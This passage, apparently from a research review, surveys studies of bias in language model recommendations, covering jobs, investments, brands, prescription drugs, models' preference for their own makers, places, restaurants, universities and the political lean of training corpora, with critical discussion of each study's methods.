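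The matching rules out the explanation that AI jobs are simply concentrated in occupations and states where models overestimate everyone's pay. Matched jobs can still differ in smaller ways, so the study also ran a paired test. For each of 495 matched pairs, the models saw the same job details twice, once with the AI-related title and once with the other title. The AI title alone raised predicted pay by 10.2%, but in the records the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. By this standard, the AI title inflated predicted pay by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027 = 1.073).

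The records used as the benchmark give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation in an area, which may be lower than what an employer pays. If companies pay AI specialists well above that rate, the models could be partly right about actual salaries even though their answers don't match the records. The test also replaced the entire job title, so words other than "AI" may have contributed to the effect.

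A model might also overrate high technology in general. Trabelsi and colleagues tested this by comparing AI degree programs with programs in 15 neighboring fields of computing, such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials each program had awarded in a given year. Relative to federal education statistics, the models' estimates were 28% higher for AI programs than for the matched computing programs. The gap was 39% against computer science alone, though that figure is based on only 84 annual records. A general bias toward high technology should have inflated the estimates for computer science too.

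Part of this overestimate seems to come from a lack of information. In 209 of the 608 annual records, the program had awarded nothing, which a model with little information about the program could easily miss. Among programs with a record for the preceding year available to the models, the gap was 15% and barely statistically significant. The result also concerns the size of AI programs, which is a poor guide to whether a student should enroll.

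### Sectors and company size in investment decisions

The investment lists had the lowest share of AI recommendations, and models also agree less about which industries to invest in. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models invented arguments about 427 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. For each company, the prompt contained equal numbers of arguments for buying and for selling its shares, and every argument predicted a price change of 5%. The evidence therefore balanced, and a consistent verdict had to come from something else, most likely what the model had learned about the company. Each model decided ten times per company, with the arguments in a different order each time. Its score for the company was

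|number of buys − number of sells| ÷ 10

A score of 1 means all ten verdicts were the same. Ten coin tosses would score about 0.25 on average, because they rarely split evenly.

The average sector scores of Meta's Llama 4 Scout ranged from 0.75 to 0.96, while those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranged only from 0.34 to 0.48. Four models had a statistically significant gap between their highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sectors. Energy scored highest for Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash, technology for DeepSeek-V3, and utilities for Qwen3-235B. GPT-4.1 and a Mistral model showed no significant gap. Some of the significant gaps may be due to chance, since choosing the highest and lowest of eleven sectors to compare exaggerates accidental differences. Lee and colleagues conclude that no sector is a universal favorite, and none came first in all four models with a significant gap. But technology came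 first or second in each of them, so they may share a weaker preference for it.

Company size had a more consistent effect. DeepSeek-V3's score was 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest quarter. Scores in three other models also differed significantly by size and tended to be higher for larger companies, but GPT-4.1's scores barely differed. Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies and attribute it to a "popularity effect", in which more text about a company gives the model a stronger prior about it.

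However, the score ignores the direction of the verdict, so ten decisions to sell count the same as ten decisions to buy. The results therefore show that models give more consistent verdicts on larger companies, as one would expect if their training data contained more about them, but not that they recommend buying their shares. The experiment also left out small companies. All 427 had been in the index for five years, so even the smallest quarter consists of large businesses.

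Firm preferences are hard to change when the evidence is mixed. When a prompt contained only arguments against a model's initial leaning, all six models reversed their decisions almost every time. Reversals were much rarer when the prompt also included some supporting arguments, even though the opposing arguments still outnumbered them. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest scores, were among the least likely to reverse. An investment firm that supplies a model with current research therefore can't assume that the research will override what the model learned in training.

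Text about companies may also bias models because it covers success better than failure. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, call this survivorship bias: companies that fail or quietly leave the market get less coverage, so a model learns mostly about the survivors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 start-ups in a fashionable field succeed and get 50 articles each, while the 90 failures get two each. The successes then account for 500 of 680 articles, or 74%, although 90% of the start-ups failed. A model that learned from these articles could badly overestimate a founder's chances even if every article were accurate. Kong and colleagues argue that survivorship bias affects models but did not test this. They cite the experiment by Lee and colleagues as consistent with their argument, but several people worked on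 both papers, and that experiment included no failed companies.

### Known brands against invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) showed three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and description of ingredients, so only the brand name differed. If the models had recommended each product equally often, the real brand would have received about 10% of the recommendations. It received all of them, in 670 valid trials across two languages and four kinds of product.

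The advantage largely vanished once the products differed. When the invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one in only 1.7% to 4.6% of head-to-head comparisons, depending on the product. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand would win half the time with an extra 0.075 stars in its rating, a 7.3% lower price or 1.6 times as many reviews. These are averages, and the models differed widely. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

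Choosing the familiar name from ten otherwise identical products is defensible, since a buyer takes less risk with a company that is known to exist. The experiment also can't show whether a famous brand would beat a less famous real one, because all the rivals were fictional. A smaller replication with batteries and charging cables suggests that the preference varies between real brands. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented rival won 43% of comparisons against Anker cables and 67% against Duracell batteries. Chu and Hou attribute this to stronger associations with Anker, but they did not measure how often either name occurs in training text, and Duracell is also well known.

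In the Bali study of restaurants and cafés, star ratings had no detectable effect on which venues appeared in the answers, but in Chu and Hou's experiment a difference of less than a tenth of a star could decide the outcome. The likely reason is that Chu and Hou put the ratings side by side in the prompt. People who ask which moisturizer is best don't normally supply a table of specifications. Unless the model searches for those details, it has little information besides the names, so the question is closer to the version of the experiment with identical products.

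### Brand-name drugs

Prescription drugs are a real market whose products are close substitutes. In October 2026 the journal *Nature Health* published *Large language models show product name convergence in drug recommendations*, by Sato and colleagues. They wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios covering 123 combinations of a disease and an active ingredient, as Wanjek (2026) reports in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*. They then asked five models which product to use. Each scenario specified the ingredient, so the models only had to choose among products that contain it.

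For each drug ingredient, a single product received an average of 97.5% of the models' first-choice recommendations, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which helped fund the work. US regulators had approved an average of 5.5 products per ingredient, so an even split would give each product about 18%. The 97.5% figure comes from about 880,000 answers, and the models largely agreed on which product to recommend.

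The favored products were mostly brand-name drugs that rank high in Google searches and have their own Wikipedia pages. Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, adds that the models tended to neglect recently approved products and the ones that doctors prescribe most, and that they sometimes recommended products no longer on sale. The neglect of the most prescribed products suggests that the models were not following medical practice. They may have recommended discontinued drugs because text about those drugs remains online and in training corpora.

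In the study's simulation, replacing the actual mix of prescriptions with these recommendations raised annual drug costs by $55.6 million. Wanjek puts that at roughly eleven times the original total, whereas Pace gives an increase of just over 1%. JST describes the potential increase as marked, which fits the higher figure better. The estimate assumes that doctors and pharmacies would always follow the models' first choice. Instructing the models to prioritize cheaper or generic products changed their answers somewhat, but the recommendations stayed concentrated on a few products.

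### What marketing in the prompt can do

Marketing can reach a model through its training text or through text supplied when it answers. Experiments have mostly tested the second route. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a test of twelve models on 33 physician-written clinical cases. Including a clearly labeled advertisement for a drug raised the share of answers that chose that drug from 35% to 47.6%.

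In their skincare experiment, Chu and Hou tested several styles of advertising copy by adding a few persuasive phrases to the description of one invented brand while keeping the specifications identical. Without such phrases, the invented brand beat the real one about 4% of the time. Fabricated claims of clinical evidence raised this to 73% and customer testimonials raised it to 51%, but warnings of limited stock raised it to only 12%. The fabricated evidence had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. The most aggressive claims raised the invented brand's success rate to 92% with GPT-4o-mini but lowered it to 9% with Claude Sonnet.

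The benefit depends on competitors not doing the same. When one of nine invented brands made such claims, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When three made them, the share recovered to 55%, and when all nine did, to 94%. An invented brand that made no such claims while others did got no recommendations, so each had a reason to make them, even though together they gained almost nothing. When all nine made the same claims, the products were nearly identical again, and the models again favoured the familiar brand.

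These experiments show that models respond to marketing in the prompt. They do not measure how past advertising affects a model's training. That effect could well be large for drugs, since manufacturers promote brand-name products heavily and promotion creates web pages, but nobody has isolated it.

### Preference for a model's own maker

Companies that develop models have their own products to promote, so their models might favor those products. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested for this with a word-association task. A model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of positive and negative words, and writes one of the names beside each word. A model with no preference would give each name equal shares of the positive and negative words.

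In their public chat applications, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly preferred their own names. When Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through the interface for software developers, the preference disappeared. They suspected that this was because the model lacked information about its identity, which the chat application supplies at the start of its hidden instructions. So they added a line to the prompt that gave GPT-4o either its true identity or its rival's. The table shows how often GPT-4o favored the GPT name, by giving it a positive word or giving the rival name a negative one; 50% means no preference.

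| Identity assigned in the prompt | GPT compared with Gemini | GPT compared with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| The rival in the comparison | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The preference followed the assigned identity almost completely, and it extended to the companies behind the models. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT and 10% of the time when the prompt identified it as the rival model. The effect appeared even with an invented model, Kingo, and its invented maker, Ramp AI. The training data can't have contained anything about either.

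Executives' reputations still affected the models' choices. Gemini 2.0 Flash favored Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's Sam Altman in about 95% of answers, whichever identity the prompt gave it. Even when the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it favored Altman over Pichai only 38% of the time. Lehr and colleagues attribute these baseline differences to how well known the executives are. But Altman is also very well known, so the tone of the coverage may matter more than the amount.

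Word associations don't necessarily affect advice, so the researchers also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to evaluate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. Each description linked the option to one of two rival models, for example by having a candidate praise the model or a product run on it. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the ratings significantly favored the option linked to the identity that the prompt assigned to the evaluating model. The differences were small, often under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. When identified as ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the GPT-powered security software 5.74 and the Gemini-powered version 5.62. When identified as Gemini, it gave them 5.60 and 5.88.

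Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't just playing the part the prompt assigned to them, since telling them to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results. This isn't decisive, because a model could also play the part of a ChatGPT that regards itself as neutral. The distinction matters little to someone asking for advice about software, because the ratings lean the same way in either case.

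### Which explanation fits

The amount of text about an option explains part of these results. It fits the firmer opinions about large companies, the dominance of real brands over invented ones, and the drugs that are prominent online but not often prescribed. None of these studies counted names in a model's training corpus, so the evidence is less direct than the evidence linking exposure to judged popularity in OLMo. The amount of text doesn't explain self-preference, which reversed depending on whether the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT or as Gemini, even though the training text was the same.

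The most natural defense of a lopsided recommendation is that the favoured option really is successful. AI has grown very quickly, so a model that recommends it may be well informed. The salary test by Trabelsi and colleagues is the best evidence here because it compares the models' premium for AI jobs with a recorded one. It suggests that the models exaggerate a real advantage, subject to the doubt about prevailing wages. Market success is a poor explanation for the drug recommendations, because the models neglected the most prescribed products. In investment, the models did not simply favour shares that had recently done well either. In a test by Lee and colleagues, all six models sided more often with the argument that a share's recent trend would reverse than with the argument that it would continue, and the difference was statistically significant in four.

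The effect of marketing on a model's recommendations is hard to separate from the effect of the amount of text about a product, because successful marketing produces text. Either could explain why a model favours a brand-name drug with a large advertising budget, a Wikipedia page and a high position in search results. To separate them, researchers could compare products that appear equally often in a known corpus but whose makers spent very different amounts on advertising. The experiments with advertisements in the prompt can't do this because they bypass training.

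Post-training is the least tested explanation. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that it may strengthen the preference for AI, both because human raters reward ambitious-sounding answers and because developers present models as AI assistants. An assigned identity makes models favor a particular company. If identifying as an AI similarly made them favor AI in general, a model prompted to act as a human careers adviser should recommend AI less often. That experiment would be cheap to run. In the existing experiment, AI appeared in three quarters of the lists although the instructions did not mention that the model was an AI, so an explicit reminder isn't necessary. The model may still have learned that identity during post-training.

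The strongest of these studies change one thing in the prompt: a job title, a brand's specifications or the model's assigned identity. They can show what triggers a preference in a finished model, but not which stage of training created it. Comparing how a base model and its post-trained version rank industries would help to show where the preference for recommending AI arose.

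## Places that models favour

People ask language models about places as well as products, including which country is safe to visit, which town would suit a family and where to eat nearby. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. In each one, they asked which of two places had more of some quality, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They required the model to choose one and answer with only its name.

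The 311 qualities ranged from food, safety and business climate to personal traits such as beauty. The places were 197 countries, the states of the US and Brazil, large American and British cities, and neighbourhoods of London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. Because the model sometimes favoured whichever option came first, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other place both times, and got no point either way if the order changed the answer. Ranking all the countries on one quality took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions. The researchers couldn't skip any pairs, because a model that chooses A over B and B over C may still choose C over A.

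ChatGPT usually ranked richer places higher, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*. It tended to pick the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia as "smarter", "happier" or "more innovative". Large parts of Africa, the Middle East, Asia and Latin America were far more likely to rank at the bottom.

### Five kinds of bias

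Kerche, Zook and Graham sort these results into five overlapping kinds of bias, according to what they think produced each ranking.

Availability bias favours places with plenty of easily collected text, mostly in English and from rich countries. France came first for "better bread", while sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula scored poorly. African breads such as kisra and bazin may simply get little coverage in English.

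Pattern bias depends on which words tend to appear near a place's name, regardless of how much text there is about the place. When asked where people are smarter, the model put every high-income country in the top category and ranked Chad last. The researchers think it was reproducing common phrases such as "high-IQ Singapore" rather than using education statistics.

Averaging bias reduces many sources to one prevailing impression. Iran came first for poetry, even though Persian text is scarce in training data and Western coverage of Iran is mostly about politics. The fame of poets such as Rumi and Hafez apparently outweighed everything else. AlgorithmWatch's *Never tell an AI you’re from Naples*, a report on a similar test of European cities, adds that averaging preserves old reputations. A new museum changed Bilbao's image within a few years, but a model that blends decades of text would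 be slow to reflect the change.

Trope bias is the repetition of clichés. Nobody measures which country has "better vibes", yet models ranked Costa Rica first and North Korea last. Costa Rica probably came first because travel writers love its slogan, "pura vida".

In proxy bias, something countable stands in for a vague quality. The United States and Israel scored highly for "entrepreneurial spirit", and the researchers attribute this to the many articles that cite the two countries' start-up counts and venture funding. Informal businesses in poorer countries produce few such figures.

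These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. The researchers inferred them from the rankings and describe the discussion as interpretive. Several explanations often fit the same result. For example, Iran's lead in poetry could be a trope, and the ranking for entrepreneurial spirit could come from word patterns. Separating them would require an open corpus in which someone could count how often each country appears and alongside which words. The Iranian example suggests that a place with little text can still rank first, which agrees with the finding by Merullo and colleagues that the names appearing together matter more than the total count.

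The audit also can't show whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data, because it never compared the answers with the training text. Mark Graham, one of its authors, nevertheless says in the Oxford announcement that AI trained on biased data "amplifies those biases further". Crime statistics could show whether a safety ranking is wrong, but most of the 311 qualities, such as vibes, have no comparable reference standard.

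### Would the model rank places without being forced to?

A model forced to choose between two countries may produce a ranking it would never give otherwise. When the researchers asked ChatGPT through its ordinary interface for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria and a list of countries. Even under the strict instruction to choose one country, about 16% of the comparisons ended in ties or refusals, most often on insulting questions about stupidity or ugliness.

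Forced choice also hides how strong a preference is. The audit used a temperature of 0.1, which greatly magnifies small differences in probability. If the model gave Germany a probability of 55% and Brazil 45%, the software would pick Germany about 88% of the time, and the scoring would usually record a full win. A long and orderly ranking could therefore be the result of many slight preferences.

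Kerche, Zook and Graham accept that their forced-choice format suppresses nuance, and they recommend open-ended questions for future work. But they argue that the answers are part of what the system gives its users, because they asked the questions through OpenAI's public interface for developers. Forcing a choice also lets outsiders estimate associations inside a closed model whose probabilities they can't see. When ChatGPT answered without being forced to choose, the countries it named were all high-income and mostly Western.

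*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) found that models rated richer places higher on traits such as intelligence and work ethic. More realistic prompts produced results consistent with those ratings, and bias also appeared with open-ended requests. AlgorithmWatch concedes that hardly anyone would ask a model to rank Europe's "most intelligent" cities, but says that companies and public administrations are almost certainly using such models, and that the same associations could affect their decisions.

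The forced choices are therefore reasonable evidence about a model's associations, but researchers can test how much those associations affect its advice only by asking the model for advice.

### Restaurants in five American cities

Chen and colleagues asked five models to recommend ten restaurants near each of 304 neighborhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They repeated the request for 320 fictional users who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby or were visiting. Then they matched the answers against a database of real venues.

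On average, 31.1% of the distinct names matched no venue in the area. Each name counted once, however often it appeared, so the share of all suggestions that were invented may be different. A few of the unmatched names may be real restaurants, because the main database dates from 2024 and the matching rejected anything more than about ten kilometers from the center of the neighborhood. Adding listings from 2026 barely changed which neighborhoods had the highest rates.

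The models also left out 94.2% of the real venues within five kilometers. Some of these omissions were unavoidable, because with 320 users and ten names per answer, a model could name at most 3,200 venues around each neighborhood.

A second version of the experiment removed this limit. For each neighbourhood, the researchers drew 100 real venues at random, gave the model their names and addresses, and told it to choose ten. Invented names almost disappeared, but on average each model still never chose 41.5% of the venues. Chance can't explain this, because a model picking at random would leave a given venue out of one list with probability 0.9 and out of all 320 lists with probability 0.9³²⁰, or about two in a quadrillion.

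The list stopped the models from naming restaurants that don't exist, but it did not fix how they chose among real ones.

There is only weak evidence that lower quality justifies passing over 41.5% of the venues. A venue with one standard deviation more Yelp reviews (on a logarithmic scale) had 39% higher odds of being recommended, compared with only 2% for a Yelp rating one standard deviation higher. The prompt contained neither review counts nor ratings, so the link to reviews probably reflects what the models had learned about the venues in training. Still, reviews, ratings, prices and visitor data together explained little of the variation, and most of what drives the selection remains unknown.

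In a simulation where 10% of restaurant visits followed the models' recommendations, the average independent restaurant gained about $14,300 a year, while the average McDonald's lost about $42,400. The models therefore did not simply favour the biggest names, even though real skincare brands dominated invented ones. A likely reason is that McDonald's appears in a lot of text, but rarely in passages that recommend a place for dinner.

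The advantage of rich countries in the forced choices doesn't necessarily extend to rich neighbourhoods within a city. Invented names were more common around neighbourhoods with fewer restaurant visits, fewer reviews and fewer graduates, but also, other things being equal, around those with higher incomes. The share of venues the models left out had no significant relationship with income.

### Newer models and web search

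Chen and colleagues compared two older models with their successors on the open-ended request.

| Models compared | Names that matched no venue | Venues never named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-6 Luna | 35.2% → 24.3% | 97.7% → 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.7% → 23.5% | 95.3% → 90.4% |

The newer models invented fewer names. They also named more of the real venues, up from 2.3% to 8.9% for OpenAI's models and from 4.7% to 9.6% for Google's, but still left out about nine in ten.

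When GPT-6 Luna could search the web, its share of unmatched names fell significantly in only two of the five cities. Its coverage of real venues did not improve in any city and became significantly worse in three.

Pitenin's Bali study found a similar problem in four assistants that search the web. They never recommended 85.6% of the cafés, restaurants and bars, or 72.6% of those with at least fifty Google ratings. Only one name, with ten of more than 12,000 mentions, appeared to be invented. This differs from the American figure partly because Pitenin looked up unmatched names individually and counted one as invented only on strong evidence. About 12% of the mentions remained unresolved. The assistants more often recommended places that had closed, which happened 93 times. Norly, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, funded and ran the study, though it published its plan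 before collecting the main data.

Search helps a model find out what exists, but search engines have their own rankings, so the model still has trouble finding businesses that rank low. In Bali, the assistants cited one beach club's website more than any other site. It received 5.3% of all citations, more than twice Tripadvisor's share.

The role of search engines is easier to see with news, because a model has to search for anything that happened after its training. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, wrote questions about 1,901 events in nine countries. They compared the news outlets that three search engines returned with those that four models found through web search. They varied the user's location and the language of the question separately. A "local" asked from the country in its own language, and a "foreigner" asked from the United States in English.

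For local users, 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. All four models returned a smaller domestic share, by 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points. For the other kinds of user, the results varied from model to model.

The study also measured how much each system relied on the same few outlets. The effective number of outlets is 1/C, where C is the probability of getting the same outlet twice when picking one at random from each of two random answers. A system that draws evenly on 100 outlets has a C of 0.01 and an effective number of 100. For questions in English about any one country, every model had a lower effective number than the search engines. In local languages the results were mixed, and xAI's Grok drew on a wider range than the search engines.

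The models in this study, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are several generations old, so the exact gaps may have changed. There is no agreed standard for how much news should be domestic. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues want a balance, because foreign outlets sometimes offer perspectives that domestic ones lack.

### Universities, new homes and holidays

A poor university recommendation matters more than a poor restaurant recommendation because it can affect a career. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to recommend master's programs for 360 fictional students from 40 countries. Each student stated their gender, nationality and financial background, and asked for three universities where they had a good chance of admission.

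Between 52% and 80% of each model's suggestions were universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. Those two countries have about 19% of the universities in the QS World University Rankings, which the study used as its catalog, so their share of the suggestions was roughly three to four times their share of the catalog. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest coverage, suggesting universities in 48% of the countries in the catalog, compared with 17% for Gemma 7B. Of the 46 Indian universities in the rankings, Llama suggested one and the other two models suggested none.

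A share of the catalog is a debatable standard for students who want to go abroad, since many of the most prestigious universities are American or British. But these students had stated their finances and asked where they could get in, and an expensive university on another continent is often a poor fit for someone with little money. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger current models may well be able to name more universities.

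Models show a similar lean when they recommend where to live, travel or start a business within the United States. Dudy, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Opportunities*, found consistent demographic biases in the towns and cities that models recommended. They warn of a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which places that already do well attract still more people and money, though the study did not observe this effect.

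The *Supplementary material for Unequal Opportunities* reproduces the questions used in the study, which were real ones from Reddit and simplified versions of them. One family moving to Michigan wanted a town of under 30,000 people with cheap rent, water within walking distance and no prison nearby. Visitors to Arkansas asked for sights that are not on the usual top-ten lists. A model that defaults to the best-known places would help neither the family nor the visitors.

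Even after travellers have chosen a destination, models may also give them vaguer advice if the country is poor than if it is rich. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2025), five models answered about 100,000 travel requests, and their recommendations for poorer countries were less distinctive and named fewer specific locations.

### Telling a model where the user is

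Stating a location can lead a model to suggest options it would otherwise leave out. When Shailya and colleagues added a request for universities "regionally accessible from my location", Gemma began to suggest universities in Ghana and Nigeria.

But the same regional request reduced South Africa's score to zero in all three models. Without the request, the country had scored well on this measure, which combines how many of a country's universities a model names with how those universities rank nationally. India and Brazil scored zero with or without the request. The suggested universities also became less prestigious. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's average reputation score fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while its accessibility score, which is based on distance and the student's finances, rose only from 0.31 to 0.40. Some loss of prestige is expected when a student restricts the search to one region,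 but the restriction can't explain why South Africa's score fell to zero.

Details about where a user comes from can also invite stereotypes. In the restaurant study, the models sent tourists to more expensive venues than local residents, even though both had the same income and the models chose from the same 100 venues. High-income users also got more expensive venues than low-income users. To check whether budget explained these differences, Chen and colleagues gave every user the same budget and repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini. Eight of the 13 significant differences between user groups remained.

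*Racial Steering by Large Language Models* analyzed GPT-4's answers to 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes in ten large American cities. GPT-4 steered minority homeseekers towards neighborhoods with lower opportunity indices, which score how well an area supports its residents' prospects.

Many chat products automatically add the user's location to the prompt, whether or not it is relevant to the question. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) tests how this affects answers that don't need a location. It pairs each of 100 general requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, with 193 countries. The location appeared in a user profile above the request, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), or in both. The table shows how often the answer mentioned the location.

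| Model | User profile | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

Without a stated location, the rate was at most 0.04% for every model. With one, a user in Kiribati who asked for a metaphor about time got the response "Time is a tide in Kiribati". Even a profile that gave the location as "Unknown" had a small effect on Llama, which sometimes treated the word as a place name. The system prompt also included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged the models to use the location, but the user profile lacked this instruction and usually had a larger effect.

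Col and Chan did not test recommendations, so it is unclear how often an unneeded location changes what a model tells people to buy or study. They counted only explicit place names, so they would have missed subtler shifts, such as cheaper suggestions for users in poorer countries. They tried to train two of the models not to mention locations unnecessarily, but this made almost no difference to Llama and made Qwen mention them more often. They suggest changing how prompts are built instead. The simplest change would be to include the location only when the question depends on it.

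## Viewpoints that models favour

People also ask language models for advice on politically divisive questions, such as which party to vote for or whether a city should close its centre to cars. Around 13% of eligible voters in the UK may have used a chatbot to inform their choice (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025, cited in Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*).

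A viewpoint can also change advice that doesn't look political. Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that a petrol car gets 9 for price and 3 for emissions, and an electric car gets 5 and 9. If an adviser gives emissions a weight of w and price the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

petrol: 9(1 − w) + 3w = 9 − 6w

electric: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

The electric car wins whenever w is above 0.4. Two advisers who agree on every fact about the cars can still recommend different ones, and the buyer won't know why unless the advisers state their weights. A model that learned from text in which emissions matter a great deal may apply a high weight that nobody deliberately chose.

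### Political text in open corpora

Ceron and colleagues measured how much political text such models learn from. They chose three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, because their training corpora don't overlap. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each corpus, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which covers both centrist texts and texts with no political content.

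| Corpus | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
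| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data has less than half as much political text as the pretraining corpora, but that text leans further left. Documents on both sides cover the federal government, climate protection and China. Left-leaning documents more often cover minority rights and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often cover taxation, gun laws and Christianity.

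The next step was to compare the corpora with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus's stance is

(S − O) ÷ (S + O)

so 300 documents in favour and 100 against would give 0.5. To find each model's stance, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They put every statement to the model in 72 versions, 30 times each, and averaged the answers on the same scale from −1 to 1. The models generally favoured more welfare spending, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society. They mostly opposed free-market economics and restrictive migration policy. Across seven pairings of a model with text it had trained on, the correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88.

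### How much the correlation shows

Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue. For Falcon 2 it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because that model gave many invalid answers. The other five pairings all involve versions of OLMo 3, so the average of 0.88 is much weaker evidence than seven independent results would be.

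The pretraining corpora's stances on the eight issues are also similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match another family's corpus about as well as its own. The result is what one would expect if models absorb the leanings of their training text, but showing that a particular model got its leanings from its own corpus would require corpora that disagree.

The labels come from language models, which might themselves be biased. In a test on American news articles, the classifiers recognized 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which would make the corpora look less left-leaning than they are. False positives are harder to rule out, because around 94% of Dolma 3 is neutral and even a low error rate on neutral documents would produce many wrong labels. If the classifiers wrongly labelled 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning,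 these would be about a quarter of the left-leaning total, and the true left-to-right ratio would be 1.3 instead of 1.77. If they also wrongly labelled 1% as right-leaning, the true ratio would be about 2.4. The direction of the skew is more certain than its size. Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, without any classifier, and again found more from the left in the three corpora they could check.

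A single left-right axis is also coarse. It has no good place for someone who wants both free markets and open borders, and "left" may mean something different in the American articles used to test the classifiers than in European voting guides. Treating the eight issues separately avoids some of this problem.

Finally, Ceron and colleagues stress that their study is correlational. OLMo 3's base model already leans in the same directions as its post-trained versions. This fits the account in which post-training strengthens a lean that pretraining created, although base models answer such questions erratically. If developers used other models to write some of the example answers, part of the lean in the post-training data would come from those models.

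### Retraining models on partisan text

A direct way to test whether training text causes a model's political lean is to change the text and see whether the lean changes. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this with two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued pretraining each model on six collections of text, which were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news outlets and from Reddit forums. They measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that gives an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each between −10 and 10.

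Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. In an extreme case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were far smaller. On average, news text changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 and its economic score by 0.61, while Reddit text changed them by 1.60 and 0.90. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

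The shifts also affected practical tasks. When Feng and colleagues turned the RoBERTa versions into hate speech detectors, those trained on left-leaning text scored one to two points higher on hate speech against Black people than those trained on right-leaning text. Left-leaning misinformation detectors were stricter with right-leaning outlets, and right-leaning detectors showed the opposite pattern.

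Partisan text can cause a political lean, but a modest amount added after pretraining usually has only a modest effect. Reviewing later work, Ceron and colleagues similarly report that further training has made models slightly less left-leaning, and that changing a model's leaning in one language also changes it in others. They leave open how much altering a current model's training data would shift its stances.

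### Questionnaires and realistic requests

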